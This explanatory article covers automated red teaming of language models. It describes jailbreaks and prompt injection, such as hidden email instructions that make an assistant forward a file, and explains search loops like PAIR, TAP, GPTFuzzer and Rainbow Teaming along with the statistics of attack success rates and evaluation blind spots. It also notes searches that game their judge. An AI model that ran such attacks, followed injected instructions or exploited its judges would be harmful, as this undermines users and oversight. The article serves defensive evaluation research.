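# Risks of using language models to optimize attacks on other language models

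## Language models that attack other language models

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile outsider does. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red team a model before releasing it and often continue afterwards. At first, people wrote the attacks by hand, one at a time. Other language models now do much of this work, and they can write hundreds of thousands of attacks, using the responses to try again. This makes testing cheaper and far larger in scale, but the weaknesses a developer finds may depend on what the attacking model tends to write.

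*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical email assistant that summarises a user's messages to explain how Microsoft's red team breaks an attack down into its parts. A scammer can send the user an email with hidden instructions for the assistant, which may follow them because language models often fail to tell their developer's instructions apart from the text they are processing. A tester can check for this without harming anyone by filling a mailbox with invented messages and adding one with a hidden instruction to forward a dummy file to a second test address. She then asks the assistant for a summary and sees whether the file arrives.

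In this test, the assistant is the *target*, the language model or agent under attack. (An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending mail, as well as produce text.) If a second language model writes the email with the hidden instruction, that model is the *attacker model*. The *judge* is the program or model that decides whether the attack worked, or how close it came. Here, the judge can be a few lines of code that check whether the file arrived. If the assistant ignores the email, the attacker model can receive a record of what happened and write a new version to try. This cycle of proposing an attack, trying it, scoring it and using the result to propose the next is a *search loop*.

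### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and adaptive attacks

A *jailbreak* is an input from the user that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. In *direct* prompt injection, the user writes that text, for example to make a company's customer-service bot ignore or reveal the rules the company has set for it. The email example is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads while working for somebody else.

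Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had previously assumed a model's attacker was also its user. Once a model reads web pages and incoming mail, strangers can attack it through them, and the user becomes the victim. They found that invisible text on a web page could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's browser when it read the page. Authors use the term "prompt injection" differently, and Greshake and colleagues include some attempts to get round content restrictions, which are jailbreaks under the definitions used here.

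An injection test often ends in an action that a program can check, but a jailbreak test ends in text that a person or a model must judge for harm. Jailbreak results therefore tend to depend more on how reliable the judge is.

The simplest way to test a target is to run a fixed list of known attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the main virtue of such benchmarks is that anybody can run the same list on several models and compare the results, but the benchmarks measure only harms somebody has already thought of. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to how the target or its defence behaves. Fixed and adaptive attacks can produce very different results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured the difference for agent hijacking, its term for a form of indirect prompt injection,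 and published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025.

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test in which an agent does office tasks and encounters planted instructions. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest attack already in the test worked 11% of the time. Human red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one of AgentDojo's four simulated environments, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments. The 11% figure was a sound measurement of the old attacks, but it understated what a determined attacker could do to the same model. This problem grows as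 developers get better at blocking public attacks. In NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI describes models' increasing robustness to known static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking.

### What an attack success rate counts

All these percentages are *attack success rates* (ASRs). An ASR is the share of test cases in which an attack works. A test case is usually a goal, such as getting the dummy file forwarded, and an evaluator may allow one attempt at each goal or several hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much hangs on this. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

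1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, that comes to 98%.

A paper introducing one jailbreak method compared it with a rival method but gave the two unequal numbers of tries. For its own method, it drew eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. The rival method got a single response at the end of its run. The reported attack success rates were 89% and 31%, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these figures can't show which method is better. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and, without adding a jailbreak, put each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study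 had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. The 83% somewhat overstates the danger, because many of the 160 requests are fairly innocent, but it still shows that a sophisticated attack may score well merely because it gets more tries.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed against agents. When CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times on five hijacking tasks, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been 57% likely to succeed, 25 attempts would have broken practically every case, but about a fifth were never broken. The chance of success must therefore have varied widely between cases, and in some it was probably close to zero. Repeating an attack exposes weaknesses that it exploits only occasionally, but finding out whether the remaining cases are safe requires a different attack.

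A single model can thus have many attack success rates. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat in February 2026, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate was zero after 200 attempts.

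The judge also introduces errors. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, it will on average report a success rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally vulnerable targets, with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge leans towards false alarms on the first target and missed successes on the second, so the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would think the second target is safer.

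### From hand-written attacks to trained attackers

In 2022, most red teaming was still done by hand. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) was published with a dataset of 38,961 attacks that people had written against Anthropic's models. A few months earlier, a group at DeepMind had argued that the expense of writing attacks by hand limits both their number and their variety.

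That group instead had a language model write the tests. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. The attacker was also Gopher, and the judge was a smaller version that they had trained to recognise offensive text. They gave the attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It produced half a million different questions, mostly ordinary ones, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

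Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores highly, in this case questions that drew offensive replies. The success rate rose more than tenfold, to above 40%, largely through one kind of question. By then, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker model had converged on asking what people would do if nobody could see them.

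Perez and colleagues had warned that a biased attacker model gives more probability to some topics and groups than to others, which limits the variety of its tests. Their remedy was to generate hundreds of thousands of questions, so that the rare kinds would also appear. They also compared their questions with a set written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% to 19% of the model-written ones, depending on the method. They concluded that people and models were concentrating on different failures, and that developers needed both.

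Most later work has focused on feedback. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that includes ready-made search loops such as PAIR and TAP. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with moving the team from fully manual probing to testing with automated support, though people still choose the risks and design the larger attacks. OpenAI uses manual, automated and mixed testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the mixed method, in which people write a first batch of attacks and a model generates more from it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. To address this, the company rewarded an attacker model for differing from its own past attempts as well as for succeeding.

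A year later, OpenAI reported better results from a stronger attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections against the agent built into its Atlas web browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, receive a full trace of how the agent would have reasoned and acted, and revise the draft, several times over. OpenAI reported seeing strategies that were absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports, but it did not say how many, so it is hard to know how much the attacker widened the search. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger attacker of the same general sort, whose attacks the company used to train GPT-5.6.

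### What developers do with the results

The most obvious use is to judge whether a target is robust enough to release. A successful attack proves that the target has a weakness, but a search that finds no successful attack proves much less. Perez and colleagues called such a result evidence of low risk only "on the distribution of tested cases". A *blind spot* is a weakness in the target that an evaluation does not find. Blind spots always make the target look safer than it is, so running the same evaluation on a larger scale will not average out the error as it would random noise.

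Researchers also use ASRs to compare defences, such as two filters that screen incoming email for an assistant. A blind spot in the attacker model doesn't change the filters' ranking if it hides the same amount of weakness in both, but it can reverse the ranking if it hides more in one. For example, one filter might stop every kind of attack the attacker model usually writes and no other kind, while another stops half the attacks of every kind. The first filter would get a perfect score but do worse than the second against attackers who write other kinds of attacks. Designers can produce a filter like the first without intending to cheat, if they tune it on attacks from the same source as the test.

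The third use is as training data. OpenAI trains the Atlas agent to ignore the attacks that currently defeat it, and uses records of those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair. A weakness that no attack has exposed gets fixed only if the fixes for other attacks happen to cover it. If the developer then measures progress with the same attacker model, the ASR goes down whether or not that weakness was fixed. Later models can be affected too. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI turns red-teaming findings into automated evaluations that it can rerun on later models, and these evaluations can miss the same weakness.

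How much damage blind spots do in practice depends on the *attacker prior*, which is how likely an attacker model is to propose each kind of attack before it gets any feedback from the target. Feedback can only reward attacks that have been tried, so the search may never test a kind of attack that the attacker model almost never writes. A good search loop might still find the same weaknesses from any starting point by using the target's responses, in which case the prior would hardly matter.

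If it does, a second question is whether separate evaluations that use similar attacker models have *correlated blind spots*, which are weaknesses that the evaluations miss together more often than they would if their misses were independent. A developer, a government institute and an outside firm may all test the same model, but their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that each would catch what the others miss. Suppose two evaluations each miss a tenth of a model's weaknesses. If their misses are independent, both miss only one weakness in a hundred. If both rely on attacker models that behave similarly, the share could be close to one in ten.

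## How the search loops work and where the attacker model shapes them

How much the attacker prior matters depends on what a search loop does after its first proposals fail. Most published loops refine a single attack, grow a tree of attacks, breed a pool of attacks, or fill a grid with them. Researchers first applied these four designs to language models between September 2023 and February 2024, and people still build on them. *AutoPI* (2026), a system that tests agents for prompt injection, divides today's automated attackers into models trained by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, and systems that run a language model or a search procedure in a loop. The second group includes versions of PAIR and TAP adapted from jailbreaks to injections.

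### Refining one attack: PAIR

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) comes from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. It needs only what an ordinary user has, which is the ability to send the target text and read the reply. The tester gives the attacker model a goal the target should refuse to help with, plus long instructions. These describe one of three approaches (role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority) and include examples with reasons why they might work. The loop then runs as follows:

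1. The attacker model writes an attack.
2. The target replies. It has no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
4. After a failure, the program adds the attack, the reply and the mark to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new attack.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each goal and stopped each one after three attempts. They chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt. Further attempts added less and less, and beyond about 50 the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Although PAIR is a refinement method, it gets most of its results from fresh starts, which depend heavily on what the attacker model tends to write before any refinement.

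The instructions are part of that tendency. Against Vicuna, a small open model, the role-play instructions accounted for 82 of 88 successes. The experiment can't show whether role-play was Vicuna's main weakness or the attacker model, Mixtral, was better at writing role-play than the other two kinds of attack. When Chao and colleagues removed the examples from the instructions, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%, and the attacks seemed to them more direct and less creative.

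### Growing a tree: TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In their main experiments, each round had four steps:

1. For every attack still in play, the attacker model writes four variants.
2. A second model, the evaluator, deletes variants that no longer ask for the original thing.
3. The target answers the remaining variants and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
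4. If more than ten attacks are left, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The search stops after ten rounds if no attack has succeeded. PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variant per attack and no deletions. On 50 harmful requests to GPT-4, TAP succeeded 90% of the time with an average of 29 queries (attacks sent to the target), while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 40. The branching seems to matter most. With only one variant per attack, TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the off-topic check, it fell to 72%, and the search needed more than twice as many queries.

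However, branching widens the search less than you might expect from the number of candidates. Every attack in the tree derives from the first four variants, which one model wrote from one request. By the third round there can be 40 candidates for ten places, and an attack that got a partial answer will rank above one that got a flat refusal. A technique that gets only refusals until its third rewrite will therefore tend to drop out before then.

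TAP remains a common starting point. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes it as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step, and extends it by giving the attacker several identities.

### Breeding a pool: GPTFuzzer

Software testers have long used *fuzzing*, feeding a program altered inputs until something breaks. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to jailbreaks. Its search starts from *seeds*, 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and posted online, each with a blank space for the harmful request. A *mutation operator* then turns existing templates into new variants. Ordinary fuzzers make random edits, which would turn most sentences into nonsense, so *GPTFUZZER* used ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT could write a new template in the same style, merge two templates, add text at the start, shorten, or rephrase.

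The loop itself is short:

```
pool = seeds
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    parent = choose an attack from pool
    child  = mutate(parent)       # a language model rewrites it
    reply  = target(child)
    if judge(reply) is a success:
        add child to pool
return pool
```

A lot depends on the line that chooses a parent. A standard rule picks the attack with the highest value of

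r̄ + *c*√(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

where r̄ is the attack's average reward so far, *N* is the number of rounds, *n* is how often the search has already chosen this attack, and *c* is a constant. The left-hand term favours attacks that have done well and the right-hand term favours neglected ones. Yu and colleagues found that this rule still spent most of its effort on a few lineages, meaning an attack and its descendants. Their own rule cuts the reward for long lines of descent and sometimes returns to an ancestor. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best template it found worked on 60% of 100 requests, compared with 55% for the standard rule and 37% for choosing parents at random. Favouring past successes clearly pays, so designers have good reason to do it even though it narrows the search.

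*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that selecting on a single score can still raise that score by exploiting one lineage repeatedly. To prevent this, it groups attacks into "species" and considers these groups when choosing parents, so that other lineages survive.

When nearly every attack in an evolutionary search scores zero, selection has almost nothing to go on, and the search depends on what the attacker model or a list of strategies puts forward next. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attacker and target, with three secrets hidden in the target's instructions. Each round had ten attacks, and the attacker model then rewrote the five best. The program also had a list of more than 40 strategies and reserved some attempts for those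 it had used least. Five defences that relied on a model to protect the secrets failed after between 39 and 277 rounds. In each case, the scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped within a single round. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells tools for checking such defences.

*Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes two other systems, both of which evolve something larger than prompts. AgenticRed evolves whole testing systems, and EvoSynth searches over attack programs and repairs them when they fail to run.

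### Filling a grid: Rainbow Teaming and its successors

In the designs above, all attacks compete with one another. *Quality-diversity search* limits the competition to similar attacks. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced for evolutionary computing in general. The user picks features that solutions can differ in and divides them into a grid. Each cell keeps the best solution found so far with that combination of features, so a strong role-play attack can't replace a weak attack of another kind.

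*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds a grid of 100 cells from ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack. At each step, the program takes a random attack from the grid and chooses a different cell to fill, preferring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack once for the new category of harm and once for the new style. If the result is too similar to the original attack, the program discards it. Otherwise, the program sends it to the target, and the judge compares the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current attack. The program keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful answer.

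The search chooses the cell beforehand partly to counter the attacker prior. Otherwise, Samvelyan and colleagues write, the rewriting model might "neglect entire categories". The similarity check also helps keep the attacks varied, by limiting how much the search copies its strongest attacks from cell to cell. Without the check, the share of attacks in the final grid that worked on Llama 2 7B Chat rose from about 92% to 99%, but a measure of shared wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

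Designers can use such a grid to estimate *technique coverage*, the share of the techniques in a fixed list for which at least one attack worked. But Rainbow Teaming files each attack under the style the program requested, without using a classifier to check which style the attack really has. If the model writes another role-play when the program requests a different style, the role-play goes into that other style's cell, and the grid looks better covered than it is.

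Even when the labels are accurate, solutions that spread evenly over the chosen features can still be similar. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argued that the best solutions in a MAP-Elites grid are likely to sit close together in the underlying search space because they have a lot in common. The fixed features are also a limit, as Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge, because the grid has no cell for a style its designers didn't list.

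RainbowPlus (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack that scores above a threshold instead of one per cell. Against one 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, it collected about 10,400 different prompts, while Rainbow Teaming's grid holds 100. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods' prompts were about equally diverse, but they calculated this from a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the top-scoring attack in each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computing. The result therefore doesn't show whether the other ten thousand prompts add new techniques or just new wordings.

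*EvoFlint* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to strategies for whole conversations, and had 39 strategies after five generations. Its average attack success rate was 36% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 60% and 99% against the other targets. It found no successful attack on Claude in the chemical and biological category. Claude may be robust there, or the search may never have produced the right strategy. The experiments stopped when the budget ran out, and *EvoFlint* acknowledges that longer runs might fill more of its map of strategies.

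### What other mutation operators can reach

In all four designs, a language model rewrites whole sentences or passages. It can change an attack's entire framing in one step, keep the text fluent, and adapt to the target's replies. In practice, the search is limited to the kinds of text the model has learned and tends to write.

Word substitution is an older and simpler method, in which a program swaps words for synonyms or changes their spelling according to fixed rules. It uses no attacker model, so the search isn't affected by a model's phrasing habits or refusals. It works well for testing small variations of an attack, which can show, for instance, that a filter reacts to one particular word. But it can't turn a plain request into a role-play, because that takes many changes at once, and most of them achieve nothing alone.

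Gradient-based search works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The best-known method is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. A program with access to the target's weights estimates which token changes would make a compliant answer more likely, tests the most promising ones, and repeats. The result is usually gibberish that no person would write and a language model would almost never propose.

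In tests by Chao and colleagues, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR used at most 90. GCG also can't run directly on a model whose weights are secret, and only 4% of the attacks it found on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4, compared with 27% of PAIR's. GCG's attacks are also easy to spot because they contain gibberish. A filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

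Two comparisons on Llama 2 7B Chat do not settle whether gradient search breaks targets that rewriting cannot. Mehrotra and colleagues list success rates of 54% for GCG and 4% for TAP, but they took the GCG figure from an earlier version of the PAIR paper. The revised version, which uses different requests and a different judge, reports 2% for GCG and 4% for PAIR.

### Why selection can't replace a missing proposal

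A little notation makes the role of the operator clearer. Let *p*(*i*) be the share of the current parents that use technique *i*, and let *M*(*i*→*j*) be the probability that the mutation operator turns an attack using *i* into one using *j*. The share of new attacks that use technique *j* is then

*q*(*j*) = Σ*ᵢ* *p*(*i*) *M*(*i*→*j*)

If an attack of type *j* works with probability *s*(*j*), and the successes become the next parents, the expected share of *j* among those parents is roughly

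*q*(*j*) *s*(*j*) / Σ*ₖ* *q*(*k*) *s*(*k*)

The success probability *s*(*j*) appears only multiplied by *q*(*j*), so if the operator never produces technique *j*, the technique's share stays at zero even if it would work every time. If the operator produces it once in a thousand attempts, the search needs a thousand attempts on average to try it once.

A search can still move beyond its first proposals. A technique that the model can't reach from the seeds may be one rewrite away from a later attack, and in a loop like PAIR the target's replies can change what the model writes next. There is evidence that building on earlier attacks helps. When Samvelyan and colleagues made their system write each attack from scratch, it did worse. But a search can only build on attacks that selection keeps, so good feedback helps most when the intermediate attacks leading to a new technique already score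 well.

A made-up search over three generations shows how quickly the pool of parent attacks can narrow. Four techniques are possible against the target: role-play and claims of authority each work 30% of the time, translation works 60%, and encoding the request always works. The attacker model mostly writes role-play and never encodes anything. The program makes ten attacks per generation, adds the successful ones to the pool, and chooses parents from it at random. In this example, a rewrite keeps its parent's technique.

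| Generation | Role-play: tried / worked | Authority: tried / worked | Translation: tried / worked | Encoding: tried / worked | Parents in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 role-play, 1 authority |
| 2 | 7 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 role-play, 1 authority |
| 3 | 8 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 role-play, 1 authority |

The search tried translation once, with a 40% chance of failure, and it failed. That left no parent for later attempts, so the search never tried translation again, although it was twice as effective as anything in the pool. Role-play's share rose from six in ten attempts to eight in ten. Role-play and authority are equally effective, but by the end role-play had worked 6 times in 21 and authority once in 8, so a reader of the results would conclude that the target is weaker against role-play. The search never tried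 encoding, the only technique that always works.

Reserving an attempt for the least-used technique, as Deep and colleagues do, would have brought translation back in the second generation. It would have helped with encoding only if someone had already listed encoding as a technique. *AutoPI* takes this approach further: it works through a fixed catalogue of injection techniques and reports how many it covered. According to *AutoPI*, most earlier injection attackers optimise for success and the number of queries, but not for variety.

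### Where the attacker prior enters

The attacker model's habits can enter a search loop at seven points, some of them before the target has answered anything.

The search starts from a pool of seeds. In Rainbow Teaming, a language model writes them, so the pool reflects its preferences from the beginning. GPTFuzzer uses human seeds, so its pool initially reflects the habits of people who posted jailbreaks online. Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of seeds matters on 46 requests that no human template had got past Llama 2 7B Chat. Starting from the five best templates, the search succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries. Starting from templates that had never worked on that model, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359 queries. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions or structures, and that it is hard to find new patterns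 of attack.

The attacker model's prior has the most influence on its first proposals. One way to weaken that influence is to have something else choose the technique. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that attackers that find their own strategies by trial and error end up with a narrow range of successes. Their system draws on about 13,000 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. A small neural network learns which combinations of request and tactic tend to work, and selects the ones the attacker model is instructed to use. Against Mistral 7B, the system's more aggressive setting succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 25% for random combinations. The attacker model still writes the text, so it can carry out an unfamiliar tactic badly.

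Rewriting brings the attacker model's prior back in every generation, because the model pulls each attack towards its own usual phrasing. Rainbow Teaming's similarity check discarded about 24% of rewrites for staying too close to the parent. But the check compares an attack only with its parent, so it would not detect the model making the same changes to many different parents.

The attacker model also has to infer why an attack failed. Asking it to write out its assessment helps a little. When Chao and colleagues removed this step from PAIR, success fell from 93% to 87%. But it is seldom clear from a refusal what caused it. If a separate filter blocked the topic and the attacker model attributes the refusal to tone, it will adjust the tone in its next attempts.

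A system that remembers past successes can carry a preference for certain attacks from one search to the next. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a library of attacks and running statistics on each of them. One agent reads research papers, proposes new attacks and writes their code. Each attack enters the library after a trial run, and the agent has to revise any that succeeds less than 30% of the time. For each new test, another agent looks up similar past cases and picks attacks that did well. The library helps, since the full system scored 82% against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 75% for a version with only the human-made attacks. But both the trial and the statistics put an attack that rarely works at a disadvantage, even if it exploits a weakness that no other attack reaches. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of the attacks is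 "ultimately bounded by the capabilities and biases" of the system's models.

A commercial attacker model has usually had safety training, so it may refuse to write an attack or write a weak one. Chao and colleagues suspected this was happening when GPT-3.5 did worse as PAIR's attacker than two open models with less safety training, though GPT-3.5 also had more trouble with the required output format. If the refusals cluster around particular subjects, the evaluation will test the target least on those subjects.

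The choice of judge also shapes the search, because the judge determines which attacks are used to generate later ones. In Rainbow Teaming's safety experiments, the attacker and the judge were both Llama 2 models, as was one of the four main targets. A judge from the attacker's family might share its biases about what counts as a successful attack and miss unfamiliar kinds of harm. The system's cybersecurity tests give some reason for concern, because judges from the Llama family classed every attack in the final grids as successful, while human experts put the rate at between 80% and 94%, depending on the target. The gap might come from the shared model family or simply from a lenient judge. The comparison also covers only false positives, so it doesn't show how many real successes the judges missed.

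A search can also exploit its judge's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Rainbow Teaming's search found prompts that made the judge label safe answers unsafe, and then favoured those prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Deep and colleagues used no model judge and instead checked whether the target's replies contained the secrets.

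## What probability predicts about attacks that every evaluation misses

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a target is only as robust as its defence against the technique it handles worst. It follows that leaving techniques out of an evaluation can bias the result in only one direction. Let *C* be the set of all classes of technique, and let *R*(*c*) be the target's survival rate against class *c*, which is the share of test cases in which the best attacks of that class fail. If an evaluation tries only the classes in a smaller set *S*, then, as *AutoPI* points out,

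min *R*(*c*) over *c* in *S* ≥ min *R*(*c*) over *c* in *C*

The left side is the lowest survival rate among the classes the evaluation covers, and the right side is the lowest among all classes. Omitting a class can raise the minimum but never lower it. If the survival rates for three classes are 90%, 80% and 30%, an evaluation that omits the third gives a minimum of 80% instead of 30%. Other errors, such as a judge's false alarms, can still make a target look weaker than it is.

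An evaluation can also overstate robustness by trying a class of attack too little. *AutoPI* quotes figures from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to turn injection, in which planted text imitates the formatting of a conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could also use turn injection, so it must have used it poorly.

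### The chance of trying a technique at all

Suppose an attacker model proposes a certain technique with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. The chance that it proposes the technique at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the same formula as for repeated attacks, except that *p* is now the chance of trying the technique rather than the chance of succeeding with it.

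| Chance of proposing the technique on each attempt | Tried at least once in one run of 500 attempts | Tried at least once in ten such runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If an attacker model proposes a technique once in a thousand attempts, a single run will probably miss it by chance, and repeating the run fixes that. If the model proposes it once in a million attempts, ten runs hardly help because they all share the same prior, and an even chance of seeing the technique once would take about 690,000 attempts. A different attacker model that proposes the technique once in a hundred attempts is almost certain to try it in a single run.

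Feedback changes *p* during a search loop, so the formula is most accurate for an attacker that gets no feedback, or for the early part of a search, before anything has worked.

Researchers can predict fairly well what more attempts by the same attacker would achieve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the attacker, target and judge fixed and let the chance of success vary between harmful requests. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests for which all *N* attempts fail then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is small if many requests have a tiny chance of success. With α at 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, halving that share takes nearly six times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language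 Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every attempt failing falls exponentially for any single request, but the average across requests falls more slowly because requests with tiny success probabilities come to dominate it.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They caution that the fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, target and judge. They also found that one attack method had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but a higher one by the fifteenth.

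*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar forecast from the most dangerous queries in a small sample. 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when 900 queries were used to predict the risk among 90,000. The method assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. The paper also compares two attacker models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, each of which had to be forecast from its own sample. In one example, Sonnet's worst queries were more dangerous and got worse faster as the sample grew, but generating ten times as many queries with Haiku was still the better use of the same budget. A good forecast for one attacker model therefore doesn't predict what another would find.

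### When two evaluations miss the same weakness

If two evaluations each miss a share *m* of a target's weaknesses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both evaluations always miss the same weaknesses. With *m* at 20%, both miss 4% of the weaknesses if their misses are independent, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and the full 20% if ρ is 1.

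Misses can also become correlated because some weaknesses are harder to find than others, so a high ρ does not prove that the two attacker models have similar habits. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed this idea for separately written versions of a program, which can fail on the same difficult inputs even if the programmers never communicate. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied it to the search for faults.

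Let θ(*i*) be the chance that one application of a method misses fault *i*, and let *m* be the average of θ over all the faults. Two separate applications both miss fault *i* with probability θ(*i*)², so the average share that both miss is

*m*² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Comparing the two formulas gives ρ = Var(θ) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

For example, suppose each of two evaluations always finds the same two thirds of the weaknesses and misses each of the remaining, harder ones 60% of the time. Each evaluation then misses 20% of all weaknesses. Both miss any given hard weakness with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and since hard weaknesses are a third of the total, both miss 12% of all weaknesses. A correlation of 0.5 gives the same figure, even though the two evaluations' results are independent for any given weakness. The joint miss rate is 12%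 whether the hard third consists of techniques that the attacker models rarely propose or techniques that they propose often but that only occasionally work on this target.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, compared 48 programs that various AI agents had written to one specification. They found 429 test cases on which at least two programs failed; if the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115. They traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

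With two different methods, A and B, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, and the share that both miss is

*m*_A × *m*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative when each method is good at finding what the other tends to miss, and the pair then does better than independent methods would. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) had already shown that this is possible for program versions.

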